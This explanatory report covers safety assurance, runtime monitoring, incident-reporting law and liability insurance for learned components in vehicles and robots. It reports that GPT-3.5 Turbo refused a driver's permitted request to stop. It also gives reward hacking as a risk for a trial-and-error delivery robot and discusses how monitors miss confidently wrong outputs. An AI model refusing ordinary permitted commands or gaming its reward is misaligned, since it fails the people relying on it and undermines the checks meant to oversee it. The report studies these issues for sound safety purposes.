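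Standards could specify how makers report their evidence rather than set a single maximum error rate for all learned components. A single maximum would ignore the other safeguards around each component and tempt makers to choose an easy test set. For every error rate, a maker would have to state what counted as one trial, how many independent trials there were, what confidence those trials support and whether the errors occurred together. The press maker could still choose 95%, but an assessor would see whether the figure came from 59 different hands or from three seconds of video.

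## What must be watched once the product is in use?

Testing before sale can miss the rarest failures, so makers have to keep looking for them afterwards. A runtime monitor in each product checks the machine-learning component and switches to a simpler system if it detects a problem. The maker also collects records from all the products it has sold and looks for patterns over months or years. The EU and the United States already set reporting deadlines for automated vehicles, but no rule specifies how much worse a model may get before its maker has to act.

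### Monitors, limits and votes

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a system that stays safe when its learned component fails. A maker can use one or combine them.

The first is to add a monitor and a backup that doesn't use AI. For the warehouse robot, the backup could simply cut the power to the motor. The monitor can check the component's inputs, its outputs or its internal state, but each check has weaknesses:

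- An input check looks for images unlike the training data. A brightness limit will reject a black image, but it won't notice a worker in an unfamiliar posture.
- An output check looks for implausible results, such as a person who jumps from four metres away to nine in a tenth of a second. It misses errors that look plausible.
- A check on the network's confidence works only if confidence falls when the network is wrong. Classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

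The monitor can be a neural network too, for example a smaller one trained on the first network's outputs. The maker then has to justify how independent the two are. This would be difficult if the first network mistook crouching workers for boxes, because the monitor may have learned to treat that answer as normal.

The monitor also has to react in time. A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that distance is 1.4 metres, so a monitor that detects the mistake when the worker is one metre away is too late.

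The second approach is to let the network choose freely within safe limits. A fixed speed limit is simple, but if it is low enough for the worst case, the robot will crawl everywhere and the network will have little left to decide. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions for systems that can't respond instantly. The engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the supervisor blocks any command that would make *h* negative. For a robot at distance *d* from a stationary worker, they could use

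*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*.

This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only if *d* is correct. In the warehouse robot, *d* comes from the neural network. If the network outputs four metres when the worker is one metre away, *h* is positive and the supervisor lets the robot drive on. The maker would need a separate distance sensor to make the guarantee useful.

The third approach is redundancy, in which several networks vote or the system combines their results. As with the three-sensor car, this helps little if the networks fail together, so TR 5469 suggests making them differ, for example by using separate labelling rules. It also suggests using simulation to show that they have no common cause of failure, although a simulation that finds no such cause hardly proves that none exists.

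All three approaches can therefore fail because of a shared blind spot. If a component fails once in 1,000 encounters and its monitor catches 90% of those failures, one encounter in 10,000 ends in an undetected failure. But the maker has to measure the 90% on the component's real failures. A monitor that catches 90% of artificially blurred images might miss every crouching worker the component fails to detect.

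### A monitor in simulated rain and glare

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any object it classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

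| Result | Count | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector failures that the monitor caught, difficult scenes | 29 of 31 | 93.5% | About 79% to 99% |
| False alarms, ordinary scenes | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

In one run, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor flagged that a tracked person had disappeared without leaving the area. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector, so its computing load would be a poor reason to leave it out.

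If each run represented one minute of driving, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean about two needless interventions an hour, which could be dangerous if the car braked hard each time. The rate also covers only the ordinary scenes, and false alarms seem more likely in bad weather.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute the misses to a gap in the rule and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Applying it requires information about which objects are real pedestrians. The simulator has this information, but a car on the road would need another source for it.

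The experiment may also overstate how well the monitor works. The paper describes the detector's failures as violations of the same rule the monitor checks. A carmaker can therefore learn little from the 93.5% about dangers the rule omits, such as a pedestrian whom the detector never finds.

### A safe way to stop

When a monitor raises an alarm, the product needs a safe response. The European Commission's binding regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when a car reaches the limits of its operational design domain or has a fault that prevents it from driving. The car must stop in the safest possible place, and should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres. The car may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

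The car must recognise limits such as rain, fog, low light and missing lane markings. This check is useful, but it wouldn't help a detector that can't detect reflective strips, because a pedestrian wearing them can appear in conditions well within those limits. The fallback manoeuvre also depends on perception, because the car has to find a safe place to stop. If the car uses the same camera network for this, the fallback may have the same blind spot as the system it replaces.

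### Finding drift in the field

A runtime monitor checks one event at a time, but drift usually appears only in records from many events. The inputs can change, as when a new kind of electric scooter becomes common in a city, or the correct answer can change, as when a new traffic law gives an old sign a different meaning.

The cheapest way to look for drift is to compare new inputs with the training data, because no one has to label them. But this check could raise a false alarm if new factory lighting changed the inputs without making the model less accurate. It would also miss a change in the law that altered the correct output for the same inputs.

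A more direct method is to label a sample of images from the field and measure the errors. Suppose a detector missed 5% of people before sale. With 1,000 independent new examples, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the maker can't reliably tell a miss rate of 6% from one of 5%. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect the difference.

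TR 5469 recommends using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. It treats recording field data as viable only "if conditions allow". ISO/PAS 8800 also includes measures for the carmaker to keep the safety argument up to date while the product is in operation. Neither document sets a deadline for telling an authority about a problem.

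### Reporting to authorities

The deadlines come from law. They differ mostly in whether a maker has to report only crashes or also less serious warning signs.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Collision with an injury that needs medical help, an air bag deployment or damage above a threshold | Without delay | Binding |
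| The same | Problems the maker must remedy, such as driving outside the design domain or failing to reach a safe stop | One month | Binding |
| The same | All listed occurrences, including user errors, repairs and tampering | Every year | Binding |
| US Standing General Order | Specified crashes, including those with a death, hospital transport or air bag deployment | Five calendar days after notice | Binding on named companies |
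| The same | Other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems | Monthly | Binding on named companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation occurrences | Event that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours after awareness | Binding |

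#### Road vehicles

The European Commission's regulation covers automated parking and driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route. It refers to damage above "a certain threshold" without specifying the amount. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for parking systems but left the reporting duties unchanged.

The American order is broader in one respect, because it also covers Level 2 driver assistance, where the driver must keep watching the road. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore cannot omit a crash just because the system switched itself off a second earlier.

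According to NHTSA, the current version of its crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025, and in 2026 the agency sought approval to extend the data collection for another three years. Because the order covers only crashes, a car that drove outside its design domain without crashing would appear in a European report but not an American one.

UN Regulation No. 185 will add duties in the countries that apply it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report critical and significant occurrences and to fit a data recorder in each vehicle. The matching global technical regulation also covers monitoring after sale, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

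The UN definitions still need work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence in October 2026, along with a clear link from reported findings to corrective action and review of the approval. British officials called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent. The Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan seems overdue, since thousands of cars with the same network could all fail on the first day of a new road layout.

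#### Other products

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting performance data throughout a system's life. Its reporting deadlines will apply mostly indirectly to the products discussed here. For robots, the deadlines depend on what the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation. Medical device law already requires reports of injuries, so for those devices the Act adds only a requirement to report breaches of fundamental rights.

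The aviation rules apply whatever technology an aircraft uses. If the learned sign detector misses a No Entry sign and the aircraft enters a runway, the event clearly must be reported. A miss may not have to be reported if the pilot sees the sign and stops, so the maker would have to record such misses itself to notice the detector getting worse.

### When an update needs a new assessment

For cars, the main rules on software updates are in UN Regulation No. 156, which requires the carmaker to have an approved system for managing them. Before releasing an update, the carmaker assesses whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the carmaker needs an extension of the approval or a new one. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles relies on this procedure. It also requires the car to record the software version with every logged event, so that an investigator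 can connect a crash to a particular update.

Regulation No. 156 works well for an update that adds a function or raises the maximum speed. It is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector that engineers have retrained with more night-time images. The function and design domain remain the same, but the new network may be worse at recognising wheelchairs. The regulation doesn't specify how much accuracy must change to affect the approval, so the carmaker makes the first judgement.

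The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A change that the maker described in advance, much as in an FDA change plan, doesn't count as a substantial modification, even if the model keeps learning after sale.

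The Machinery Regulation uses the same term more narrowly, for unplanned changes that require certain new protective measures. Retraining that makes a detector miss slightly more workers would probably affect the accuracy required by the AI Act, but it might not make a new guard necessary. The Commission could resolve this difference when it adds the AI requirements to the machinery rules.

EU aviation law classifies a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Both kinds need approval, but authorities have little experience classifying retrained networks.

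Under all these rules, small updates can add up to a large change unless makers also compare each new version with the original, as the FDA advises.

### How much drift is too much?

The European Commission's regulation comes closest to specifying what must be watched. It requires a yearly report showing that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for the whole vehicle, though a manufacturer may use another measure.

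Deaths are too rare to reveal most drift. Suppose a maker has 1,500 vehicles of one type on the road, the most the EU's small-series scheme lets it register in a year, and each drives ten hours a day. At the suggested limit, the fleet would have about 0.55 deaths a year. If drift tripled the risk, the expected number would be 1.6, but the chance of a year with no deaths would still be 19%. Even without drift, the chance of at least one death would be 42%.

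Authorities therefore need earlier warning signs. The European Commission has presented research on following distance and time to collision as possible signs, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these measures scored 0.883 and 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results are promising, but the data came from human drivers. An automated car may react faster and follow other vehicles more closely without being more dangerous, so it would need its own thresholds. Its maker would also have to decide in advance what to do when a car crosses a threshold. The maker might first restrict the design domain, for example by keeping the cars off the road at night until it has retrained the detector.

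### Who holds the data, and who can see it?

The maker usually holds most of the evidence. Under the European Commission's regulation, the maker prepares the yearly report and gives it to the authority that approved the vehicle, which shares the information with other authorities and the Commission. They can request the supporting data, and the maker should tell the approving authority if it has processed the data before handing it over. The reporting rules don't provide for publication.

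The car's own recorder holds much less. It must store the type of event, the reason, the time, the place and the software version, but not camera images. The regulation recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use, after which new entries replace the oldest. An investigator could learn that the car started an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03, but not whether the network had detected the pedestrian.

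Under the AI Act, makers and professional users must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This could be too short to reveal slow drift. If a detector gets slightly worse every winter, its maker needs records from at least two winters to notice.

Outsiders can see more in the United States, where NHTSA publishes charts of the reported crashes. The agency warns that companies sometimes confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance in earlier reports, and it is working with them on corrections. The order also doesn't collect the total distance driven, so researchers can't calculate a company's crash rate from the reports alone. European yearly reports must give rates per hour or kilometre, but the regulation gives the public no right to see them.

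Authorities don't always share enough information with one another. A proposal to amend the UN rules on automated lane keeping would give them 14 days to upload information about corrective action to a shared database. For Regulation No. 185, the Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for the data that authorities exchange. These rules might make companies more willing to supply details, but they wouldn't by themselves give independent researchers access.

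## Do the rules reach large pretrained models and systems trained end to end?

The car industry's rules do apply to such systems, but they give makers little help in meeting the requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers any AI method, yet its detailed advice suits a component like the stop-sign detector, a single network that the carmaker trains for one task on labelled images. Three newer designs don't fit this picture:

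| Design | Example | Requirement that becomes hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A model pretrained by another company | A car uses a general-purpose language model to interpret spoken commands | Tracing safety requirements to a dataset |
| One network trained end to end | Camera images go in and steering commands come out | Allocating safety requirements to separate components |
| A policy from reinforcement learning, or trial and error | A delivery robot learns to navigate by making many simulated trips | Defining the input space |

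### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO's document is "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions", according to its introduction. Its scope clause says that it "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and gives deep neural networks as an example. The requirements therefore still apply to a carmaker that chooses an unusual design, but the document doesn't explain how to meet them for that design.

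The section on deriving detailed safety requirements, which includes the advice on refining the input space, is about supervised learning. None of the main headings mentions reinforcement learning. Pretrained models get slightly more attention. ISO's August 2024 draft had a short annex entry on transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one task to another.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, but includes that AI's effects on the vehicle. If a car sends spoken commands to a language model in a data centre, the carmaker has to deal with wrong answers, but the document doesn't govern how the supplier built the model. ISO suggests using it as a reference if no other guidance exists.

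On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a successor series. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, planned as a full international standard, will set general requirements that don't depend on the technology, and later parts can add detail for specific methods. Both parts are still at the registration stage, so carmakers have no new requirements yet. In June 2026, ISO also began a project on example uses of ISO/PAS 8800, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, but it will produce a technical report that contains no requirements. Aviation is slightly ahead, since EASA's proposed third concept paper, also still a draft, covers reinforcement learning.

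### A model that somebody else trained

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "upstream" company that trains a general-purpose model from the "downstream" maker that puts it in a product. The downstream maker doesn't control the training data and has little access to the model's technical details. It therefore can't write data requirements and check the training data against them, as Hawkins did with the images for the sign detector.

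A carmaker also can't easily show that its tests of a pretrained model are independent, because public test photographs may have been in the training data. Collecting new, private test images after the supplier has finished training reduces this problem, but the carmaker still won't know which situations the training data left out.

Further training doesn't restore the lost control. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that even harmless-looking training examples can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Developers can also give the model plain-text instructions, but these work only if the model follows them. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests something similar under "value specification".

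Feakins and colleagues tested four models with Talk2Drive, open-source software that lets a driver control a car by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the command, and a language model chooses a script that would operate the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. The last column below shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during the average delay.

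| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 43 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 51 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105 s | At least 243 m |

Faster models could reduce the delays, but some other failures are harder to fix. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. In another run, the speech recogniser returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left.

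The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because the rule is poor. It responds to "Please speed up" with a lane change. Thirty commands are far too few to estimate how often dangerous errors occur, but the experiment shows that they can happen, so a safety case for a system like this would have to deal with them.

A purchase contract could fill some of the gap. The carmaker could ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed, give notice before changing it, describe the training data and disclose known failures. A fixed version matters most for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, because an update there could change the car's behaviour without any change to the car.

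### One network from camera to steering

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system. In a conventional design, they can also set separate targets for the pedestrian detector, the path planner and the brakes. A network trained end to end may have no separate detector to set a target for. An annex on finding software units inside neural networks may help engineers organise their checks of the code, but a layer of a network doesn't necessarily correspond to a task such as finding pedestrians.

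A single network needs more testing because it has to meet the whole car's limit by itself. Showing that it does, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. In the three-sensor car, about 1,650 would support each sensor's target with the same confidence, though the sensors would also have to fail independently.

The training data also become harder to judge. An image either contains a stop sign or doesn't, but a recording of a human driver is a good example only if the person drove well. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a set of interviews with practitioners, describes how a model might learn to associate a red light with moving forward. One interviewee wanted to trace problems from "decision to model to data". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes ways to derive requirements for end-to-end datasets from safety requirements,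 but these methods help only a maker that controls its data.

Tesla has used a network trained end to end in its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system since 2024. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so Tesla didn't need an authority to approve the network before sale. The system is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it, and UN Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case only from Level 3.

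### Models that turn instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model takes images and a written or spoken instruction and produces movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) identifies RT-2 as a turning point. RT-2's developers represented robot actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, and trained the model on web data and robot demonstrations. Such a model can therefore have the problems of both pretrained and end-to-end systems.

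Letting passengers instruct a car also adds a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for arguing that a car handles instructions safely. Engineers consider what could go wrong in nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing a junction. They also list instructions that the car should follow and what should happen when it does. Two argument templates then cover rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting suitable ones.

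Both templates are necessary because a car that ignored every instruction would never obey a request to reverse into someone, but it would also ignore a passenger who asked it to stop, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, in the CARLA simulator. Their main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in that simulator. The case study shows how to organise the argument, but a carmaker would need much more evidence to make the same claim about real roads, where passengers can phrase a dangerous request in many ways.

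### Learning by trial and error

The input space is hard to define for a robot trained by reinforcement learning because the robot's own actions determine what it encounters next. A robot that turns left will see different things from one that turns right, whereas a photograph of a stop sign stays the same whatever the detector does. Developers of such robots therefore have to consider sequences of situations and actions.

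*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning safety cases, to reinforcement learning. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but replaces the datasets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests, and an independent verification team. The developers don't see the verification team's plan while they build the system. If they train in a simulator, they must also show that it reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment.

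The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out. It receives 48 distance readings and controls the speed of two wheels. It earns a reward for getting closer to the destination, with a small penalty for entering an unsafe zone and a large one for hitting the obstacle. After training, the two teams tested it with these results:

| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 trips | Independent test, 500 trips | Starting near the obstacle, 250 trips |
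|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of trips | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of trips | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. This shows why the verification team should choose difficult situations instead of relying on random ones.

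The passing results don't establish that the requirements were met. With 1,000 trips, the 95% confidence interval around 60.2% runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. The second requirement sets a limit for every trip, but the table gives averages. A vehicle could average 16 time steps and still exceed 20 on many trips.

The targets are also far too lenient for a real delivery vehicle, for which hitting something on one trip in 13 would be unacceptable. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a physical robot, which would test the most doubtful step, the transfer from simulator to real world. The repeat might also reveal reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward in an undesirable way. They give the example of a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which might endanger its cargo.

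### A separate layer that checks every command

If nobody can verify the large model, a smaller system can check its commands before the robot carries them out. This resembles the runtime monitors described earlier, and several groups have built versions for robots:

- *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the final decision to a small module that engineers can verify. The module receives simple signals, such as distances to obstacles, and a short summary from the large model. The researchers transferred an indoor navigation policy to a physical Stretch robot without retraining it.
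- *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and uses the geometry of the work area to decide when to intervene. The study examines how the safety margin and fallback affect the robot's usefulness.
- *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a learned filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language and switches to a safer learned policy if an action might break one. The researchers also evaluated eleven vision-language models as judges of failure in robotic manipulation.
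- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use a language model to translate written safety rules into checks that run on two processors in parallel. They tested a prototype in typical situations where people and robots interact.

The small module is the easiest to defend to an assessor, but it protects only against dangers that appear in its signals. A distance sensor may stop the robot from hitting somebody without detecting that the cup the robot is carrying contains boiling water. A language-based filter might recognise the cup, but the maker would then have to verify another learned component.

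Huang and colleagues describe their prototype as a path towards Category 3 and performance level d in ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, not as a certified product. Its second processor helps if the first one breaks, but wouldn't if the language model mistranslated a rule and both processors ran the same wrong check.

### Are new component rules needed?

One position is that existing standards are enough because they set requirements for what the whole product does. The UN driving rules, for example, apply to a car regardless of how many networks it has. Yang and Wang argue that even an opaque component can fit ISO 26262 if a verifiable monitor detects its failures and brings the car to a safe state.

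*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this position. It examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An analysis under ISO 26262 gave accidental activation of the feature no special safety grade because the driver remains responsible. A second analysis, under ISO 21448, found that the perception software could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one and create a hazard. The engineers identified the danger using existing standards, but only by applying them together.

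The opposing position is that behaviour alone can't provide enough evidence. Feakins and colleagues find that current solutions under both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in cars. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for separate safeguards. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues consider component-level analysis insufficient because faults spread between software, sensors and motors, but they also want safeguards in the hardware and during operation.

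The case for new rules seems strongest for pretrained models. The maker of an end-to-end system can inspect its own recordings, and the developer of a learned policy can test its own simulator, but a company that buys a pretrained model may have no right to see the equivalent evidence. A rule about what the supplier must disclose, and when it must announce a change, would remain useful for later models, whereas a rule about the number of layers in a network would soon be out of date.

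## What do ordinary liability policies now say about AI?

Most ordinary liability policies still don't mention AI, so if a learned component injures somebody, the maker's policy may pay as it would for a snapped brake cable. But since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that excludes injuries arising out of generative AI, and it isn't clear which learned components count as generative. In the European Union, makers will face wider liability for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

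### Which policy pays when a product injures someone?

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses a man at a crossing. The driver's motor insurer may pay first, but the man could also blame the carmaker, and the carmaker could blame the company that supplied the detector. Several kinds of policy might then matter:

| Policy | What it normally covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people, damage to their property, and wrongs such as defamation | A test car hits a visitor at the factory |
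| Product liability, often part of general liability | Injury and damage from products the company has sold | The man at the crossing sues the carmaker |
| Product recall | The cost of withdrawing or repairing products | The carmaker replaces the detector in every car |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a technology product or service fails | The carmaker sues the supplier for the cost of the recall |

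Cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology behind it, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* The same faulty detector can therefore lead to claims under different policies. When vehicles, machines or medical devices cause injuries, courts similarly focus less on whether AI was involved than on whether somebody took reasonable care, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

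Even insurers can be reluctant to say which policy should pay for an AI loss. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL described four AI losses that would involve different policies, including a defective output that harms a third party. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL didn't match the losses to policies.

### Why silence worries insurers

Under silent cover, a single fault could produce many claims that the insurer never priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that inspects products on a production line. It could pass a whole defective run before anybody noticed, and the maker might then face thousands of identical claims.

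Insurers also have trouble identifying the AI claims they have already paid. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says this is because most insurers aren't set up to track AI losses and instead record them under headings such as product liability. An insurer would probably record the case of the man at the crossing as an ordinary product claim, with no mention of a neural network.

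This explanation is plausible, but it can't show how large the hidden losses are. If insurers don't record the cause, the number of labelled claims could be small whether there are many AI losses or few.

### The three Verisk endorsements

Many insurers in the United States build their policies from standard forms by the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk and is unrelated to the standards body ISO. It wrote three endorsements (documents that change a policy's terms) on generative AI, which insurers can choose to use from 1 January 2026.

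| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation or invasion of privacy |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

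The choice of form matters a great deal to the maker of a physical product. A robot is much more likely to cause bodily injury than to defame someone, so CG 40 48 would leave most of its maker's cover intact. CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 could remove cover for bodily injury, which the maker needs most.

PropertyCasualty360 (2025), an insurance trade publication, says that the standard policies were never written with this exposure in mind and that the endorsements clarify the intent. But it also says that adding one will generally reduce cover, because the policies didn't specifically exclude the risk before. A maker whose policy has no such endorsement could cite that statement to argue that it is still covered. The law firm Lathrop GPM draws a similar inference from how quickly insurers are adding exclusions.

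### What counts as generative AI?

All three endorsements define generative AI the same way. The product form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but doesn't limit the definition to them.

Every machine-learning component meets the first half of this definition. The second half is harder to apply because the forms define neither "content" nor "responses".

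#### A pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector takes in an image and outputs boxes and labels, so its maker could argue that it recognises things and doesn't create anything. The Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, similarly distinguishes ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. Introductory slides from Verisk also show a generative model taking a prompt and producing text, images, video or code.

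The insurer could answer that "responses" must mean something beyond "content", and that a box drawn around a pedestrian is a response to an image. But every trained model responds to its inputs, so under this reading the word "generative" would not narrow the exclusion at all. American courts also generally resolve real ambiguities in an exclusion against the insurer. The maker of an ordinary detector therefore seems to have the better case, but there was no leading court decision on such exclusions when Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) appeared in July.

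The maker's case is weaker if the detector is built on a large vision-language model. The definition depends on what the model can do, so a model that can write text would seem to be generative AI even if the car uses it only to locate pedestrians.

Developers may also use generative AI to make a detector that isn't generative. For the stop-sign detector described earlier, they used generative AI to add rain and glare to the training images. If the detector fails in real rain because the artificial rain was unrealistic, the insurer could argue that any resulting injury arose out of generative AI. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The insurer would still have to connect the accident to those images, which could be difficult.

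#### A voice assistant

The definition is a much better fit for a language model that interprets a driver's commands, because the model creates text or code. Feakins and colleagues found that such a model can choose the wrong lane. If a real car hit somebody after that mistake, the injury would very probably fall within CG 40 47 or CG 35 08.

A carmaker could avoid the definition by using a keyword list instead, which isn't trained on data. But the keyword rule in the same experiment made similar mistakes. The exclusion could therefore give a carmaker a financial reason to choose a component that is no safer.

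#### A robot driven by a language model

Some robots use a language model to write a plan or a short program, which other software then carries out. The definition lists text and code as examples, so it covers these robots. A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, and movements aren't listed. However, a movement that carries out a spoken instruction is a response in a fairly ordinary sense, and the underlying model can often write text too.

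The simulated delivery vehicle trained by trial and error is closer to the pedestrian detector, because it turns distance readings into wheel speeds and doesn't use language. So two warehouse robots could cause the same kind of accident, such as knocking over a shelf, and the insurer might have to pay for one but not the other.

A maker can reduce this uncertainty before buying the policy. The law firm Haynes Boone stresses that AI exclusions are negotiable, so the maker could ask the insurer to state in writing that a named component isn't generative AI.

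### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have written exclusions that apply whether or not the AI is generative. According to Big I, W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". The exclusion would clearly apply to a pedestrian detector.

However, Insurance Journal reports that Berkley introduced this exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, so it wouldn't remove general liability cover for harm to the man at the crossing. It could affect the detector's supplier when the carmaker claims the cost of the recall from it, and the carmaker's directors if investors sue them for exaggerating how well the detector works.

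According to Lathrop GPM, absolute exclusions can apply to "any product or service that incorporates AI." For a company that makes only learning-enabled systems, such an exclusion could remove most of what the policy was meant to cover.

The wording varies in two ways:

- **The technology.** ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes one insurer's definition that covers any machine-based system producing outputs such as predictions, content or decisions from data. This could include conventional software that a factory has used for decades. Other insurers name generative tools such as ChatGPT.
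- **The connection to the claim.** Haynes Boone found a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI by the policyholder. "Alleged" is an important word here, because an insurer might refuse to pay for the maker's defence before anybody has established that the product used generative AI.

A narrow definition of AI can still have a large effect if the required connection is weak, so a maker has to check both.

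### How many insurers have adopted them?

Nobody has published a count of policies with a Verisk endorsement. The best available figures come from the filings that most American insurers must make with state regulators before they use new wording.

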